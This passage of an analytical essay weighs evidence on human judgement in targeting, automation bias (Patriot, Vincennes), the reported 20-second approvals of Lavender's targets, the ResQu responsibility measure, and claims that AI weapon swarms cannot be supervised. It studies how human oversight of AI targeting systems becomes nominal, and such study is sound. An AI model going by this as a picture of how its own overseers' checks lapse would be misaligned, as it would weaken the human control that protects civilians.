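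The crew then watched the cars, which were joined by a pickup truck, for about three and a half hours. The vehicles changed direction several times, stopped so that the passengers could pray, and ended up about 12 kilometres from the team. Specialists at another site were watching the same video, and their descriptions were often less threatening than the ones the crew passed on. They also reported that children were present, but the team on the ground, which had to make the decision, never learned this. Helicopters attacked the vehicles and stopped only when the pilots saw people running away in the bright clothing that Afghan women often wear. There were 23 civilian casualties.

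Supporters of meaningful human control can fairly reply that the team lacked one element of that control, because nobody had given it the information it needed. But the Predator crew had the information it needed, had plenty of time, and was in no danger. It still passed on a more threatening account than the specialists had given it.

Lewis also cites an earlier study of his in which drones in Afghanistan caused civilian casualty incidents at ten times the rate of crewed aircraft. He attributes this to a complicated chain of command, poor sharing of information, and forces that trusted the drone's precision and neglected their own procedures. He warns that the finding is specific to that time and setting. The figure shows that a clearer picture and more time don't ensure better results, but it doesn't prove that watching for longer makes people judge worse, because drones and crewed aircraft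 may have had different missions.

In 2015, an American attack on a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz killed dozens of civilians. Heller, drawing on the legal scholar Peter Margulies, explains that the attackers first assumed the building was a Taliban base. When they noticed that it had the same kind of arch as a Taliban base nearby, they took this as confirmation despite extensive evidence to the contrary. They showed confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence that fits existing beliefs.

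It is also an example of base-rate neglect, which means ignoring how common something is in general. Arches are common in buildings in the region. If 60 per cent of Taliban bases and 60 per cent of other buildings had such arches, seeing one would not change the probability that the building was a base.

### Friendly fire

Soldiers don't want to shoot their comrades, so friendly fire is evidence that they can misidentify targets even when they are trying not to. It accounted for 24 per cent of American casualties in the 1991 Gulf War, according to figures cited by Trabucco and Heller. It also destroyed 27 of the 35 Abrams tanks and Bradley fighting vehicles that American forces lost. CNA attributes 19 of 109 American casualties (17 per cent) during major combat in Iraq in 2003 to friendly fire.

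Lewis's account of an attack near Basra in March 2003 shows how this can happen to careful people. The pilots of two American A-10 aircraft saw something orange on a convoy and wondered whether it was a panel marking friendly vehicles. They asked their controller, who wrongly said that there were no friendly forces nearby. This answer led them to conclude that the orange objects were rockets, which they had been expecting to find. They attacked, killing one British soldier and wounding four.

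These figures measure recognition, not compliance with the law. The rule of distinction protects civilians and civilian objects, so a soldier who mistakes a friendly tank for an enemy tank does not breach it by firing. We also can't assume that soldiers misidentify civilians as often as they misidentify friendly tanks. Civilians usually can't carry markings or report their positions. Friendly forces can, and Lewis says that this made friendly fire easier to reduce than civilian casualties.

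The percentages also depend on how many casualties soldiers suffer from other causes. In 2003, friendly fire caused 19 of the 109 American casualties. If there had been 900 casualties from other causes instead of 90, those 19 would have made up only about 2 per cent of the total, although American soldiers would have been no better at recognising their own side.

### Experiments on judgement

Battlefield cases are hard to interpret because investigators reconstruct them afterwards and usually look only at the disasters. In an experiment, researchers control what participants see. Heller describes a 1993 simulation by Bruce Perrin, Barbara Barnett and Larry Walrath, who asked naval officers trained in air defence to judge the threat from approaching aircraft. The officers worked through six 18-minute scenarios in which they could use radar emissions, airline routes and schedules, intercepted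 conversations, replies to radio warnings, and changes in height and speed.

The researchers varied the information between scenarios to test for particular biases, and found several. The officers ignored base rates and did not allow for how reliable each source was. The order in which evidence arrived strongly affected their conclusions, and they remembered more of the evidence that supported those conclusions. Experienced officers showed the same biases as novices.

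Leonard Adelman and Terry Bresnick examined the effect of order more closely in 1995. In their study, operators of the Patriot air-defence system saw aircraft that gave conflicting signs of being friendly or hostile. The operators were more likely to rely on misleading information when it came early, even though accurate information followed. Better sensors would not necessarily have helped, because the operators were mishandling information they already had.

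These two studies are more relevant to human control than most, because their participants did roughly what an operator at a screen does. But researchers who design scenarios to reveal a bias can only show that it exists, not how often it leads to a wrong decision on an ordinary day.

Critics also cite an experiment by Jessica Witt and James Brockmole on how holding a gun affects what people see. Colorado State University (2012) reports that 217 students looked at figures on a screen and decided whether each was holding a gun or something harmless, such as a wallet or a shoe. Some held a toy gun from a Wii games console, and others held a neutral object. Those holding the gun were more inclined to see guns.

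Heller calls the results "unequivocal", as do Trabucco and Heller, but neither work says how large the effect was. Witt, Parnes and Tenhundfeld (2020), in *Wielding a gun increases judgments of others as holding guns*, repeated the experiment as a randomised trial, partly because psychologists had begun to worry that many such findings would not replicate. They found the effect again, but it was small. According to Colorado State University's *Wielding a gun makes a shooter perceive others as wielding a gun* (2020), the difference in response time was about 8 milliseconds, and people holding a gun were 1 per cent more likely to misperceive one. Witt argues that even an effect this small matters when armed police meet the public many thousands of times. It could also matter to infantry, but it explains little about any single incident, and it is unclear whether it applies to someone who controls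 a missile with a joystick.

Fear seems to have a much larger effect. In an experiment by Arne Nieuwenhuys and colleagues that Heller describes, police officers had to decide whether to shoot suspects who were either armed or surrendering. When the officers were highly anxious, their share of wrong decisions almost doubled, to nearly 20 per cent. An operator far from the battlefield would probably feel less of this fear, but she would still be prone to confirmation bias and to giving too much weight to the first report she receives.

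### Training people to judge better

Noel Sharkey, the roboticist who doubted that machines could distinguish civilians from combatants, argued in 2012 that armed forces should find out where soldiers' ethical reasoning fails and train them better. Heller reviews the research on reducing bias and is pessimistic. Urging people to take more care has had no appreciable effect on the main biases, and teaching people about biases has not worked consistently. Training in statistics has helped with simple tasks, but researchers have not fully tested it on complex and unfamiliar ones. People who know they will have to justify a decision do somewhat better, but are still biased.

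A US Army review considered more specific techniques, such as asking soldiers to consider the opposite of what they are about to decide, or to look at the decision as an outsider would. It warned that soldiers in combat may not have time for this. That is a good objection for a patrol under fire, but it applies less to an operator at a screen. The Predator crew over Uruzgan had time to ask what they would expect to see if the cars were full of families, though asking might not have changed their minds.

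Heller concludes that there is no evident way to substantially reduce the biases most relevant to soldiers. He notes that one of the few promising methods is to change the situation in which people choose, but says armed forces can't do this because combat imposes the situation on them. Experience in Afghanistan suggests that he is partly wrong. CNA reports that the NATO-led force changed its guidance, training and planning from 2009, and that it then caused fewer civilian casualties while its missions were apparently no less effective. Lewis thinks this worked largely because soldiers had fewer decisions to make in the heat of the moment. Their commanders had given them fewer opportunities to act on their biases, even if those biases were as strong as before.

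Kodilkar (2025), in *Human Biases and Errors Impacting Military Decision Making*, observes that many studies have examined these biases in civilian life but that research on military decisions is limited. Much of the argument therefore relies on studies of police officers and students.

### When a mistake breaks the law

A mistaken attack on civilians can be a lawful error, a violation, or a war crime. Humanitarian law forbids soldiers to direct attacks at civilians, but they are judged by what they knew and could have found out at the time. In 1948 an American tribunal at Nuremberg acquitted the German general Lothar Rendulic of unlawfully devastating northern Norway as he retreated from Soviet forces. The judges thought the devastation had not been militarily necessary, but that he could honestly have believed it was from the information he had.

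Sincerely believing that a target is lawful isn't always enough, because attackers must also do everything feasible to verify it. Additional Protocol I requires them to treat a person as a civilian if there is doubt. A soldier who sincerely believes he is shooting at a fighter but ignored an easy way to check may have violated the law without wishing to harm civilians. To convict him of a war crime, a prosecutor would normally have to prove a more serious fault than failing to check.

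This helps explain a disagreement about the girls in Kunar. In his study for CNA, Lewis treats the attack as a human error and says the law reserves the term "war crime" for intentional acts or serious negligence. Trabucco and Heller say the soldiers did violate the principle of distinction. Both statements can be true, since a violation need not be a war crime, but Trabucco and Heller seem to infer the violation from the soldiers' errors and the harm they caused. To establish a violation, we would need to know how long the soldiers watched, whether they had better optics or a drone available, and whether anyone voiced doubts. The soldiers may have had time for another look, since people who are digging are not yet shooting.

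Official investigations have reached different conclusions about similar errors. After the Kunduz attack, the American military found that some of its personnel had failed to comply with the law of armed conflict, but that this was not a war crime. In August 2021 an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, seven of them children, because the military mistook their car for one that ISIS planned to use in a suicide attack. The general who investigated the strike blamed confirmation bias, as Heller notes, and found no violation of the law of war. Outsiders have reason to be cautious about both findings because the American military was judging itself, but the findings show that a bias can lead to a breach or to a lawful mistake.

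Some mistakes don't involve misjudging the target. *Mistakes in War* (2024) divides mistakes in American counterterrorism strikes into several types, including failures to detect civilians, errors in assessing proportionality, and cases in which a civilian entered the target area after the weapon's release. Perhaps nobody is at fault if a civilian walks into the area while the bomb is falling, but if a crew failed to notice a family that had been in the yard all morning, investigators should ask how carefully the crew looked.

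Repetition also affects whether a mistake is reasonable. In PBS's *How negligence, systemic issues lead to civilian casualties from U.S. airstrikes*, Lewis describes systemic problems that make American forces less careful, so the same patterns keep recurring. A pilot may make a reasonable mistake based on the information he receives. But if his superiors know that crews often receive bad information and do nothing about it, they may have failed to take feasible precautions. The people who planned the attack would then have committed the violation, even though the operator did nothing wrong.

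### Why counts of failures are not error rates

We can't work out how often soldiers misjudge civilians from Lewis's figure of about half, because it doesn't measure how often they judge them correctly. The invented figures below describe two units with the same record of mistaken attacks.

| | Unit A | Unit B |
|---|---|---|
| Groups of civilians the unit assessed | 10,000 | 50 |
| Groups it attacked by misidentification | 10 | 10 |
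| Incidents of collateral damage | 10 | 10 |
| Share of incidents due to misidentification | 50% | 50% |
| Error rate when assessing civilians | 0.1% | 20% |

Misidentification caused half of each unit's civilian casualty incidents, even though Unit A almost always recognised civilians and Unit B attacked one civilian group in five. A machine that wrongly attacked 1 per cent of civilian groups would make this mistake far less often than Unit B, but ten times as often as Unit A.

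Misidentification's share of incidents can also rise when nobody's judgement has got worse. If more precise bombs cut Unit A's incidents of collateral damage from ten to two, misidentification would account for 83 per cent of its incidents instead of 50 per cent. The proportion Lewis found may therefore partly reflect how accurate American weapons had become.

Some reviews relate casualties to the number of operations. CNA (2014) found that the rate of civilian casualties in American operations fell in Pakistan in 2013 and 2014 but rose in Yemen. These rates are more informative than bare counts, but they generally leave out the occasions when a crew watched a group, recognised them as civilians and held its fire, because forces rarely have a reason to investigate attacks they didn't make. Even a complete error rate for civilians would need a matching figure for enemy targets, since a unit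 could avoid misidentifying civilians by not firing at anyone.

The evidence therefore shows that people in control don't always judge correctly, which makes casual confidence in human judgement hard to defend. It doesn't show that operators usually misjudge, or that they would misjudge less often if they had less control.

### Whether machines would do better

Heller goes further, arguing that it is "only a matter of time" before autonomous weapons comply with the law better than soldiers ever have. Trabucco and Heller argue that machines don't get tired or frightened, and that they wouldn't mistake a vehicle for an enemy one just because they expected to find the enemy, or think they saw a gun because they were armed themselves. The roboticist Ronald Arkin, whom they cite, adds that a machine has no instinct for self-preservation, so it can risk its own destruction to gather more information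 before it fires.

Arkin's point is good, but it applies to any weapon without a crew on board. A remotely piloted drone can also wait and take risks, and this did not prevent the mistake in Uruzgan. Training data may also give a machine expectations. If most of the people digging near ambush sites in the data were fighters, the machine could learn to classify digging there as hostile, and it might then repeat the Kunar mistake wherever the force used it. Kodilkar similarly warns that biases in the data, or among the programmers, can affect an AI system's output.

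A list of human weaknesses that machines lack doesn't show that machines make fewer mistakes overall, because machines may have weaknesses of their own. A soldier might recognise a headscarf full of grass in a moment, whereas a machine's training data might never have included one. Researchers would have to carry out the systematic comparison that Trabucco and Heller called for to show that machines make fewer mistakes, and the same comparison is needed to support any claim by supporters of human control that people judge better.

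In the study for CNA, Lewis wrote that human judgement remains essential, and proposed wider human involvement before the final decision to fire. He also recommended that states compare how often autonomous and other weapons hit the wrong people. The comparison would need to use similar missions and include people who work with automated systems, since they may make errors that neither a person nor a machine would make alone.

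## How the machine changes the operator's judgement

An officer who reviews a machine's proposed targets may have all the elements of control, including a clear picture, enough time and a button that stops the attack. But to catch a wrong target, she must also be paying attention when it appears, look for evidence that doesn't come from the machine, give that evidence proper weight, and decide before the weapon fires. If she fails at any of these steps, the attack goes ahead with her approval, and she has added nothing to the machine's decision. Soldiers also misjudge targets without machines, but working with one creates new ways to make mistakes.

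### Trusting the machine in 2003

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without looking for contrary evidence or giving it weight. It can lead people to act on a wrong output, or to fail to act because the machine has raised no alarm.

The best-known military example involves Patriot, an American air-defence system that tracks aircraft and missiles by radar and fires interceptors at them. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot units shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) examines how the US Army's way of using the system contributed to these shootdowns.

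A Patriot crew can identify each radar track by hand or let the system do it, based on the track's location, speed, electronic emissions and response to a coded radio query. In semi-automatic mode, the system ranks the threats and a person decides whether to fire. In automatic mode, it fires unless a person stops it. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic mode the default, and noted that an incoming ballistic missile leaves very little time to decide. But in some of the 2003 incidents the system was in semi-automatic mode, and an operator confirmed an attack on a track the system had misidentified.

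The operator was therefore in the loop and could have refused to fire. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita attribute the operator's approval partly to training by rote drills, which gave crews little practice in judgement. Patriot also had a good reputation from the 1991 Gulf War, and crews had learned to trust it and react quickly. One researcher they cite concluded that a semi-automatic system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automatic.

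Automation bias is probably not the whole explanation. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found in 2005 that several human and technical failures had combined, and criticised Patriot's displays, software and operating procedures. Even a sceptical operator might have approved the shot, with little time and no other source of information to check the system against.

### Distrust or expectation on the *Vincennes*

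People can also reject a machine's output when it is right. In July 1988 the cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship had Aegis, a naval air-defence system with automatic functions much like Patriot's. According to Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, Aegis correctly identified the aircraft as civilian and climbing, but the crew reported that it was military and descending.

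Heller cites the disaster as an example of "undertrust", in which operators are too sceptical of an automated system and ignore its output. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) similarly presents it as algorithm aversion, the rejection of a machine's advice in favour of one's own judgement. This is plausible because the Navy's training and doctrine favoured human decisions over automatic ones.

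The alternative explanation is that the crew expected an attack. The *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian vessels at the time, and intelligence had warned of an assault that weekend. An Iraqi jet had hit another American ship, the USS *Stark*, a year earlier. The sailors could easily have mistaken an approaching aircraft for a fighter, much as the soldiers in Kunar mistook girls cutting grass for men digging in.

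Expectation seems to explain the crew's errors better than distrust does. Distrust could explain why they disregarded the system's identification, but not why they reported a descent when the system showed a climb. The 2024 study concludes that they did not seem to recognise the information. If so, they could not have distrusted it. The remedies also differ, because teaching sailors how reliable Aegis is would help a crew that distrusted it but would do little for one that misread a correct display under stress.

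### Who follows the machine's advice

Accidents can't show how often people trust machines too much. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023; preprint of an article published in 2024) tested this on 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants used features such as the shape of the wings and tail to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten more with part of the aircraft hidden and only seven or ten seconds to decide.

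In most rounds, participants then received advice and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI algorithm or a human analyst, whether it had been extensively tested or was still in training, and whether the advice was right. In a control condition, participants received no advice and could not change their answer.

Participants changed their answers in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. When the adviser was an algorithm, their likelihood of switching depended on their knowledge and experience of AI. The modelled chance of switching was 20 per cent for people with the least background, 25 per cent for those with somewhat more, and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding of it.

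These percentages understate how persuasive the advice was. A random half of it was wrong, so it contradicted a participant's first answer in only about half of the rounds. If participants rarely changed an answer that the adviser agreed with, they must have changed nearly half of the answers it disagreed with.

But switching to the advice wasn't necessarily a mistake. On average, participants identified 2.65 of the five practice aircraft correctly, when guessing would have given 2.5. Someone who does barely better than chance has good reason to listen to an extensively tested adviser. The experiment therefore shows when people rely on advice, but it is harder to tell from the switching rate when they rely on it too much.

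Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the original survey who were also no older than about 25 and had been to university. The cadets changed their answers in 14 per cent of rounds, compared with 23 per cent for the civilians. The cadets were more enthusiastic than the civilians about AI's benefits, but also more worried about its dangers and less likely to think it was more accurate than people. The researchers cautiously conclude that the cadets' trust in AI was better calibrated, perhaps because of their training.

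At least part of the difference has a simpler explanation. The cadets got 77 per cent of the practice aircraft right and the civilians only 52 per cent, so the cadets had less reason to change their answers. Showing that the cadets' trust was better calibrated would require comparing how often each group followed correct advice with how often it followed incorrect advice. In addition, the civilians answered in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot.

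Experienced personnel may even trust machines less than they trust people. *Black Box Warfare* (2026), a study in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, using a replica of an AI system that supports real targeting decisions. Its abstract, which Schneier (2026) reproduces in *AI for Military Support*, reports strong evidence of algorithm aversion, especially when a strike would cause high collateral damage, and no evidence of the automation bias that critics fear.

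This matches an experiment that the Israeli legal scholar Yahli Shereshevsky says he ran with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross. Shereshevsky (2026), *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, reports that people approved strikes more readily when the information came from a human intelligence officer than when it came from a machine. The gap disappeared when participants received more detailed information. Shereshevsky warns against relying too heavily on a single study.

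The result counts against the common claim that soldiers automatically defer to machines. Heller makes a strong version of that claim, citing research in which overtrust affected experts as well as novices and persisted when researchers warned people to verify the machine's decisions. But aversion to the machine doesn't necessarily protect civilians, because what matters is whether the operator can tell good proposals from bad ones. An operator who refuses more proposals may refuse good and bad ones alike, and a detailed explanation may make him more willing to approve both.

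### Losing attention and running out of time

Operators who neither trust nor distrust a machine too much can still miss its mistakes because they have stopped watching. Cars are a well-documented example. Before the first fatal American crash involving Tesla's Autopilot in 2016, the company's president, Jon McNeill, tested the system. He wrote in an email that he had become so comfortable with it that he drove past exits while absorbed in emails and calls, and admitted that this was "not a recommended use". In the fatal crash, Autopilot failed to distinguish a white trailer from a bright sky, and the driver had ignored several alerts to keep his hands on the wheel.

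Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita report that American safety regulators later examined nearly a thousand crashes. The regulators found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse by the driver had apparently contributed, and concluded that the design did not do enough to keep drivers engaged. These drivers were supposed to supervise the car and could take over at any moment. They also had a strong personal interest in noticing its mistakes, which an operator far from the battlefield does not have.

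In combat, an operator can't know when the machine will select a target. Heller says she must therefore either concentrate all the time, which overloads her, or relax until a target appears and then make a difficult decision immediately, when people are especially prone to error. Shorter shifts might reduce the overload, but they don't solve the problem of having to decide suddenly.

Time pressure also makes it harder to question a machine. In Horowitz and Kahn's experiment, people changed their answers about 3 percentage points more often in the harder rounds. Those rounds varied both the time limit and how much of the aircraft was visible, so the increase may not be due to time alone. In the most extreme cases, concentrating harder would not help. Heller quotes a Human Rights Watch report that an operator may have only half a second to override a machine's decision.

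### Lavender and approval in 20 seconds

Approvals in the war in Gaza were reportedly almost as hurried. In April 2024 the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call published interviews with Israeli intelligence officers about Lavender, a system that marked people as suspected militants. Officers said they had spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a strike, mainly to check that the person was a man. They also said the military knew the system was wrong in about 10 per cent of cases.

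The Israeli military denied using an AI system that identifies militants or tries to predict whether someone is one. It said its systems were tools for analysts, who had to check independently that each target complied with international law and the military's own rules.

This denial is hard to reconcile with later reporting. According to the NZ Herald, Lavender gives each Palestinian a percentage score for how likely they are to belong to a militant group, which allows the military to quickly generate many potential human targets. The newspaper reports that for another of the military's targeting tools, an intelligence analyst vets each recommendation and a senior officer adds those that pass to a bank of targets. This check is more substantial than the one the officers described, but the newspaper's account doesn't establish how long the analyst takes.

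Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin think the reports of decisions within seconds were probably incorrect. They argue, drawing on other press reporting, that the use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels commanders were prepared to accept. If so, the most important human decision may have been where to set the threshold. A commander who lowers the required score from 90 to 70 per cent controls the system but not individual attacks, and could add thousands of people to the list without looking at any of them.

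The public evidence doesn't settle which account is right. Reliable records of what each analyst saw and how long he took would help, but outsiders don't have them. If the officers' account is accurate, the approval was nominal. Twenty seconds might be enough to notice that the target is a woman, but not to find out whether a man is a fighter or merely has a similar name.

Lavender recommends targets, but people decide whether to attack them and other weapons carry out the strikes, so it is not an autonomous weapon. AFCEA, an American association for military communications, quotes the legal scholar Tal Mimran describing Gospel, another Israeli targeting system, as a "decision-support tool for commanders who may choose to disregard the recommendations".

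Because of this classification, many of the rules that states have discussed don't apply to such systems. Rosen and Anderson-Samways note in *AI Decision Support Systems* that the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 doesn't cover systems that recommend targets or rank courses of action. They attribute the lack of scrutiny to a mistaken belief that these systems leave human judgement intact.

### A hundred proposed targets

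In a hypothetical case, a machine proposes 100 targets, of which 90 are lawful and 10 are wrong. If the operator reviewing them approves everything, the force makes 10 wrong attacks. If she catches half of the wrong targets, it makes 5.

She may do worse if she tends to make the same mistakes as the machine. Suppose that in training she rejects half of the civilian vehicles that trainers show her as possible targets. The ten civilian vehicles in the queue are there because they looked enough like military vehicles for the machine to misidentify them, and she is looking at the same images. She might reject only two of them, which leaves eight wrong attacks. The number of wrong attacks therefore depends on how often she catches the machine's mistakes, which tests on ordinary civilian vehicles don't measure.

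| Case (invented figures) | Targets proposed | Wrong proposals | Caught by the reviewer | Wrong attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator approves everything | 100 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Reviewer catches half | 100 | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| Reviewer misses mostly the same ones as the machine | 100 | 10 | 2 | 8 |
| Better machine, more trusting reviewer | 100 | 5 | 0.5 on average | 4.5 on average |
| Reviewer catches half of a longer list | 1,000 | 100 | 50 | 50 |

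In the fourth case, engineers have halved the machine's errors, but the reviewer now trusts it so much that she catches only one mistake in ten. The force makes almost as many wrong attacks as it did with the worse machine and a careful reviewer. This could happen in practice. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin cite research in which people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate machines than with machines whose accuracy varied.

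A second reviewer who also catches half would reduce the 5 wrong attacks to 2.5 on average, but only if her mistakes are independent of her colleague's. If both look at the same screen, she may catch very few of the mistakes her colleague missed. A phone call to someone who can see the road could prevent more wrong attacks than approval from several extra reviewers.

Reviewing 100 targets takes three hours and 20 minutes at two minutes each, but about 33 minutes at 20 seconds each. A reviewer can also wrongly reject lawful targets, and commanders who notice this may press her to approve more.

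### Measuring the operator's contribution

Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, offer a way to measure how much a person contributes to what a system does. They ask how uncertain the outcome remains once we know everything the machine has done. Their general formula is:

Resp(Z) = H(Z | Y₁ … Yₘ, Yₐ, Yₛ) / H(Z)

- Resp(Z) is the person's share of causal responsibility for the outcome, from 0 to 1.
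- Z is the action that the whole system takes, here to attack or not.
- Y₁ … Yₘ are the machine's measurements, Yₐ is its analysis of them, and Yₛ is the action it selects.
- H(Z) is the entropy of Z, a measure of uncertainty in bits. To calculate it, one multiplies the probability *p* of each possible outcome by log₂ *p*, adds the results and reverses the sign.
- H(Z | …) is the uncertainty about Z that remains for someone who already knows the machine's variables.

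When a weapon classifies objects and an operator always makes the final decision, the formula simplifies to H(Z | Y) / H(Z), where Y is the machine's classification. The operator's share is 0 if she always does what the machine suggests, because Y then determines the outcome, and 1 if her decisions have no connection with Y.

Suppose a machine examines 100 vehicles and classifies 20 as targets. The operator attacks 19 of the 20 and none of the other 80.

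1. Overall, she attacks 19 per cent of the vehicles. H(Z) is −(0.19 × log₂ 0.19 + 0.81 × log₂ 0.81), or about 0.70 bits.
2. Among the 20 that the machine classified as targets, she attacks 95 per cent, which leaves −(0.95 × log₂ 0.95 + 0.05 × log₂ 0.05), or about 0.29 bits. Among the other 80, there is no uncertainty.
3. Weighting these by the size of each group gives H(Z | Y) = 0.2 × 0.29 + 0.8 × 0, or about 0.06 bits.
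4. Her share is 0.06 / 0.70, or about 8 per cent.

She makes the final decision on every vehicle, but the machine's classification determines almost everything that happens. If she refused five of the 20 instead of one, her share would rise to about 27 per cent.

The measure doesn't show whether her contribution is good. She would get the same 27 per cent whether she refused the five civilian vehicles in the group or five at random. The measure also has to include the vehicles that the machine rejected. Among the 20 proposals alone, the machine's classification never varies, so by this formula she would be fully responsible for the outcome even if she refused only one.

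Douer and Meyer also calculated what an ideal operator would do, assuming that she is rational, knows how good the machine is, and has information independent of the machine's. If the machine is more than twice as sensitive as she is to the difference between targets and other objects, her share falls below 20 per cent, and if it is more than three times as sensitive, her share is close to zero. Her share is higher if she and the machine's designers disagree about how bad different mistakes are, because she then has a reason to overrule the machine even if it is better than she is at recognising targets.

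A low share therefore doesn't prove automation bias, because operators should usually follow a machine that is much better at the task than they are, just as a navigator usually follows a satellite fix over a guess. Douer and Meyer conclude that broad policies of keeping a human in the loop are misleading, since people can make the final decision yet have little effect on the outcome. They add that blaming such a person when something goes wrong may be unjust.

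This is a strong objection to counting approvals as evidence of control. It is a weaker objection to control in general, because the model starts after someone has chosen to use the machine. An officer who sends a weapon to an empty stretch of road has influenced every attack it makes, even if she then approves everything it proposes. The model also leaves out decision time, so its result is the same whether she has two hours or two seconds to decide.

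### Speed, swarms and the case for limits

Heller expects all these problems to get worse. As machines become more reliable, people will question them less, and as weapons become faster and range more widely, supervising them will take more attention. He argues that people will struggle to control the targeting of one autonomous weapon and that controlling a swarm will be "cognitively impossible". Overtrust is most common when people have several tasks at once, as someone supervising a swarm does. He concludes that people will eventually have no control of any kind over war between machines.

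The political theorist Elke Schwarz reached a similar conclusion in *The (im)possibility of meaningful human control for lethal autonomous weapon systems*, a 2018 post on a Red Cross (ICRC) blog. She argues that people dealing with fast machines rely on automatic reasoning, which suppresses doubt and fits fragments of information into a familiar story. Training and experience might correct this, but only if operators can form an accurate idea of how the system works, and AI systems are often too opaque for that. AI systems also leave out whatever is hard to express as data, such as friendship or enmity. A system that recommends actions also creates a sense of urgency, which leaves even less room for reflection.

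Heller and Schwarz draw opposite conclusions from this. Schwarz fears that people will lose the ability to make moral decisions about killing. Heller thinks that less human control would lead to less unnecessary death, because people are the main source of error.

Heller quotes Ingvild Bode and Tom Watts, who studied air-defence systems and argued in 2021 that states should write the conditions for meaningful control into international law, as a line that weapons technology should not cross. On this view, if a weapon is too fast for anyone to control, that is a reason to restrict it. Heller replies that this makes sense only if losing control leads to more unnecessary death and destruction, and he expects it to lead to less.

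Bode and Watts make the stronger argument about control. Nobody can control a fast swarm, so a state must give up either the swarm or meaningful control over it, but that doesn't settle which one it should give up. Heller's argument also depends on the claim that the swarm would comply with the law better than people do, and the systematic comparison that could support this claim doesn't exist. Bode and Watts still need a reason to value control that would hold even if Heller is right about compliance.

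The source of the speed also matters. A ship's crew can't slow down an incoming missile. A state might also fear losing to an enemy whose swarms don't wait for human approval, which makes limits on such weapons hard to agree without reciprocity. But when software produces lists of buildings or people to attack, the force using it can often choose its own pace. The force could cap the number of targets each reviewer handles, or require evidence from a second source before anyone approves a strike.

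Armed forces have strong incentives not to do this. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) reports that an American Army corps used the Maven Smart System, an AI-enabled targeting tool, to do with 20 people what had taken 2,000 in 2003. Many of the 2,000 were presumably collating information, which software can do without replacing anyone's judgement. But if the 20 handled the same number of targets, each was responsible for a hundred times as many. In March 2026 the American admiral Brad Cooper wrote that humans would always make the final decisions on what to shoot, and that AI could turn processes that used to take hours or days into seconds. Both statements can be true, but the faster the process, the harder it is for humans to exercise much judgement in those final decisions.

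Greater speed can also increase harm even when every target is lawful. Shereshevsky illustrates this with a human team that finds 100 targets a year and an AI system that generates 50 a day, or more than 18,000 a year. The law permits attacks on lawful targets but doesn't require them, and armed forces have often held back only because they couldn't find or strike every target. Shereshevsky and Yuval Shany suggest stricter proportionality rules for strikes that rely on such systems, such as presuming a strike unlawful if the expected civilian harm exceeds a fixed threshold. Such a rule would limit the damage even if the operator approved every target the system proposed, but it would still depend on an honest estimate of civilian harm.

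## Operators who can obey the law and do not

An estimate of civilian harm does not protect civilians if the person making it lies. The officer watching the supply truck may see the sacks of grain, realise that the truck is civilian, and fire anyway. She controls the weapon and has judged the target correctly, so her case tests the other half of the compliance assumption, that an operator who knows what the law requires will do it.

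### Revenge, orders and permissive rules

How much control can do to prevent such a strike depends on why she fires. Suppose she alone decides to fire. The enemy battery killed her friend that morning, and she wants revenge on somebody on that road. A clearer picture or a better abort command would make no difference, because she already has everything she needs to spare the driver.

Suppose that she reports the grain and her commander orders her to fire. Her control is useful here because the missile stays where it is unless she acts, and she can refuse. Whether she refuses will depend on what she expects to happen to her if she does, and on whether the commander can hand the controls to someone else.

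An operator may also break the law when nobody is angry and nobody gives a special order, by following rules of engagement that allow strikes on any truck that leaves the depot, whatever its load. Rules of engagement can be stricter than the law, but they can't authorise what it forbids, so her strike is still unlawful. Under such rules, a careful operator may do no better than a careless one, because she takes care only to confirm that the truck came from the depot. Lowering Lavender's threshold for listing someone as a target may loosen the rules in much the same way.

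### What soldiers in Iraq admitted

The best-known figures on soldiers' willingness to break the rules come from a survey of American troops in Iraq. According to the Department of Defense's *Mental Health Advisory Team IV Findings* (2008), the survey team worked there from 28 August to 3 October 2006, mainly to assess the troops' mental health. The general commanding the multinational force had also asked for questions about battlefield ethics. The Sun Journal reports that 1,320 soldiers and 447 Marines took the survey anonymously.

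JURIST's *Pentagon troop survey finds abusing Iraqi non-combatants broadly accepted* (2007) reports that only 47 per cent of the soldiers and 38 per cent of the Marines surveyed agreed that non-combatants should be treated with dignity and respect. Seventeen per cent of each thought all non-combatants should be treated as insurgents, according to Human Rights First, an American advocacy group. The Los Angeles Times' *Long tours in Iraq may be a minefield for mental health* adds that 41 per cent of soldiers and 44 per cent of Marines would allow torture to save a comrade's life.

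Fewer people admitted to misconduct of their own, with about 10 per cent saying they had mistreated non-combatants or damaged property unnecessarily. *Effectiveness of battlefield-ethics training during combat deployment* (Warner, Appenzeller and colleagues, 2011) breaks down the soldiers' answers. Some 37 per cent said they had insulted or cursed non-combatants to their faces, 13 per cent that they had unnecessarily damaged or destroyed private property, and 6 per cent that they had unnecessarily hit or kicked a non-combatant. Eleven per cent said members of their unit "modified" the rules of engagement to accomplish the mission, and 6 per cent said members ignored them.

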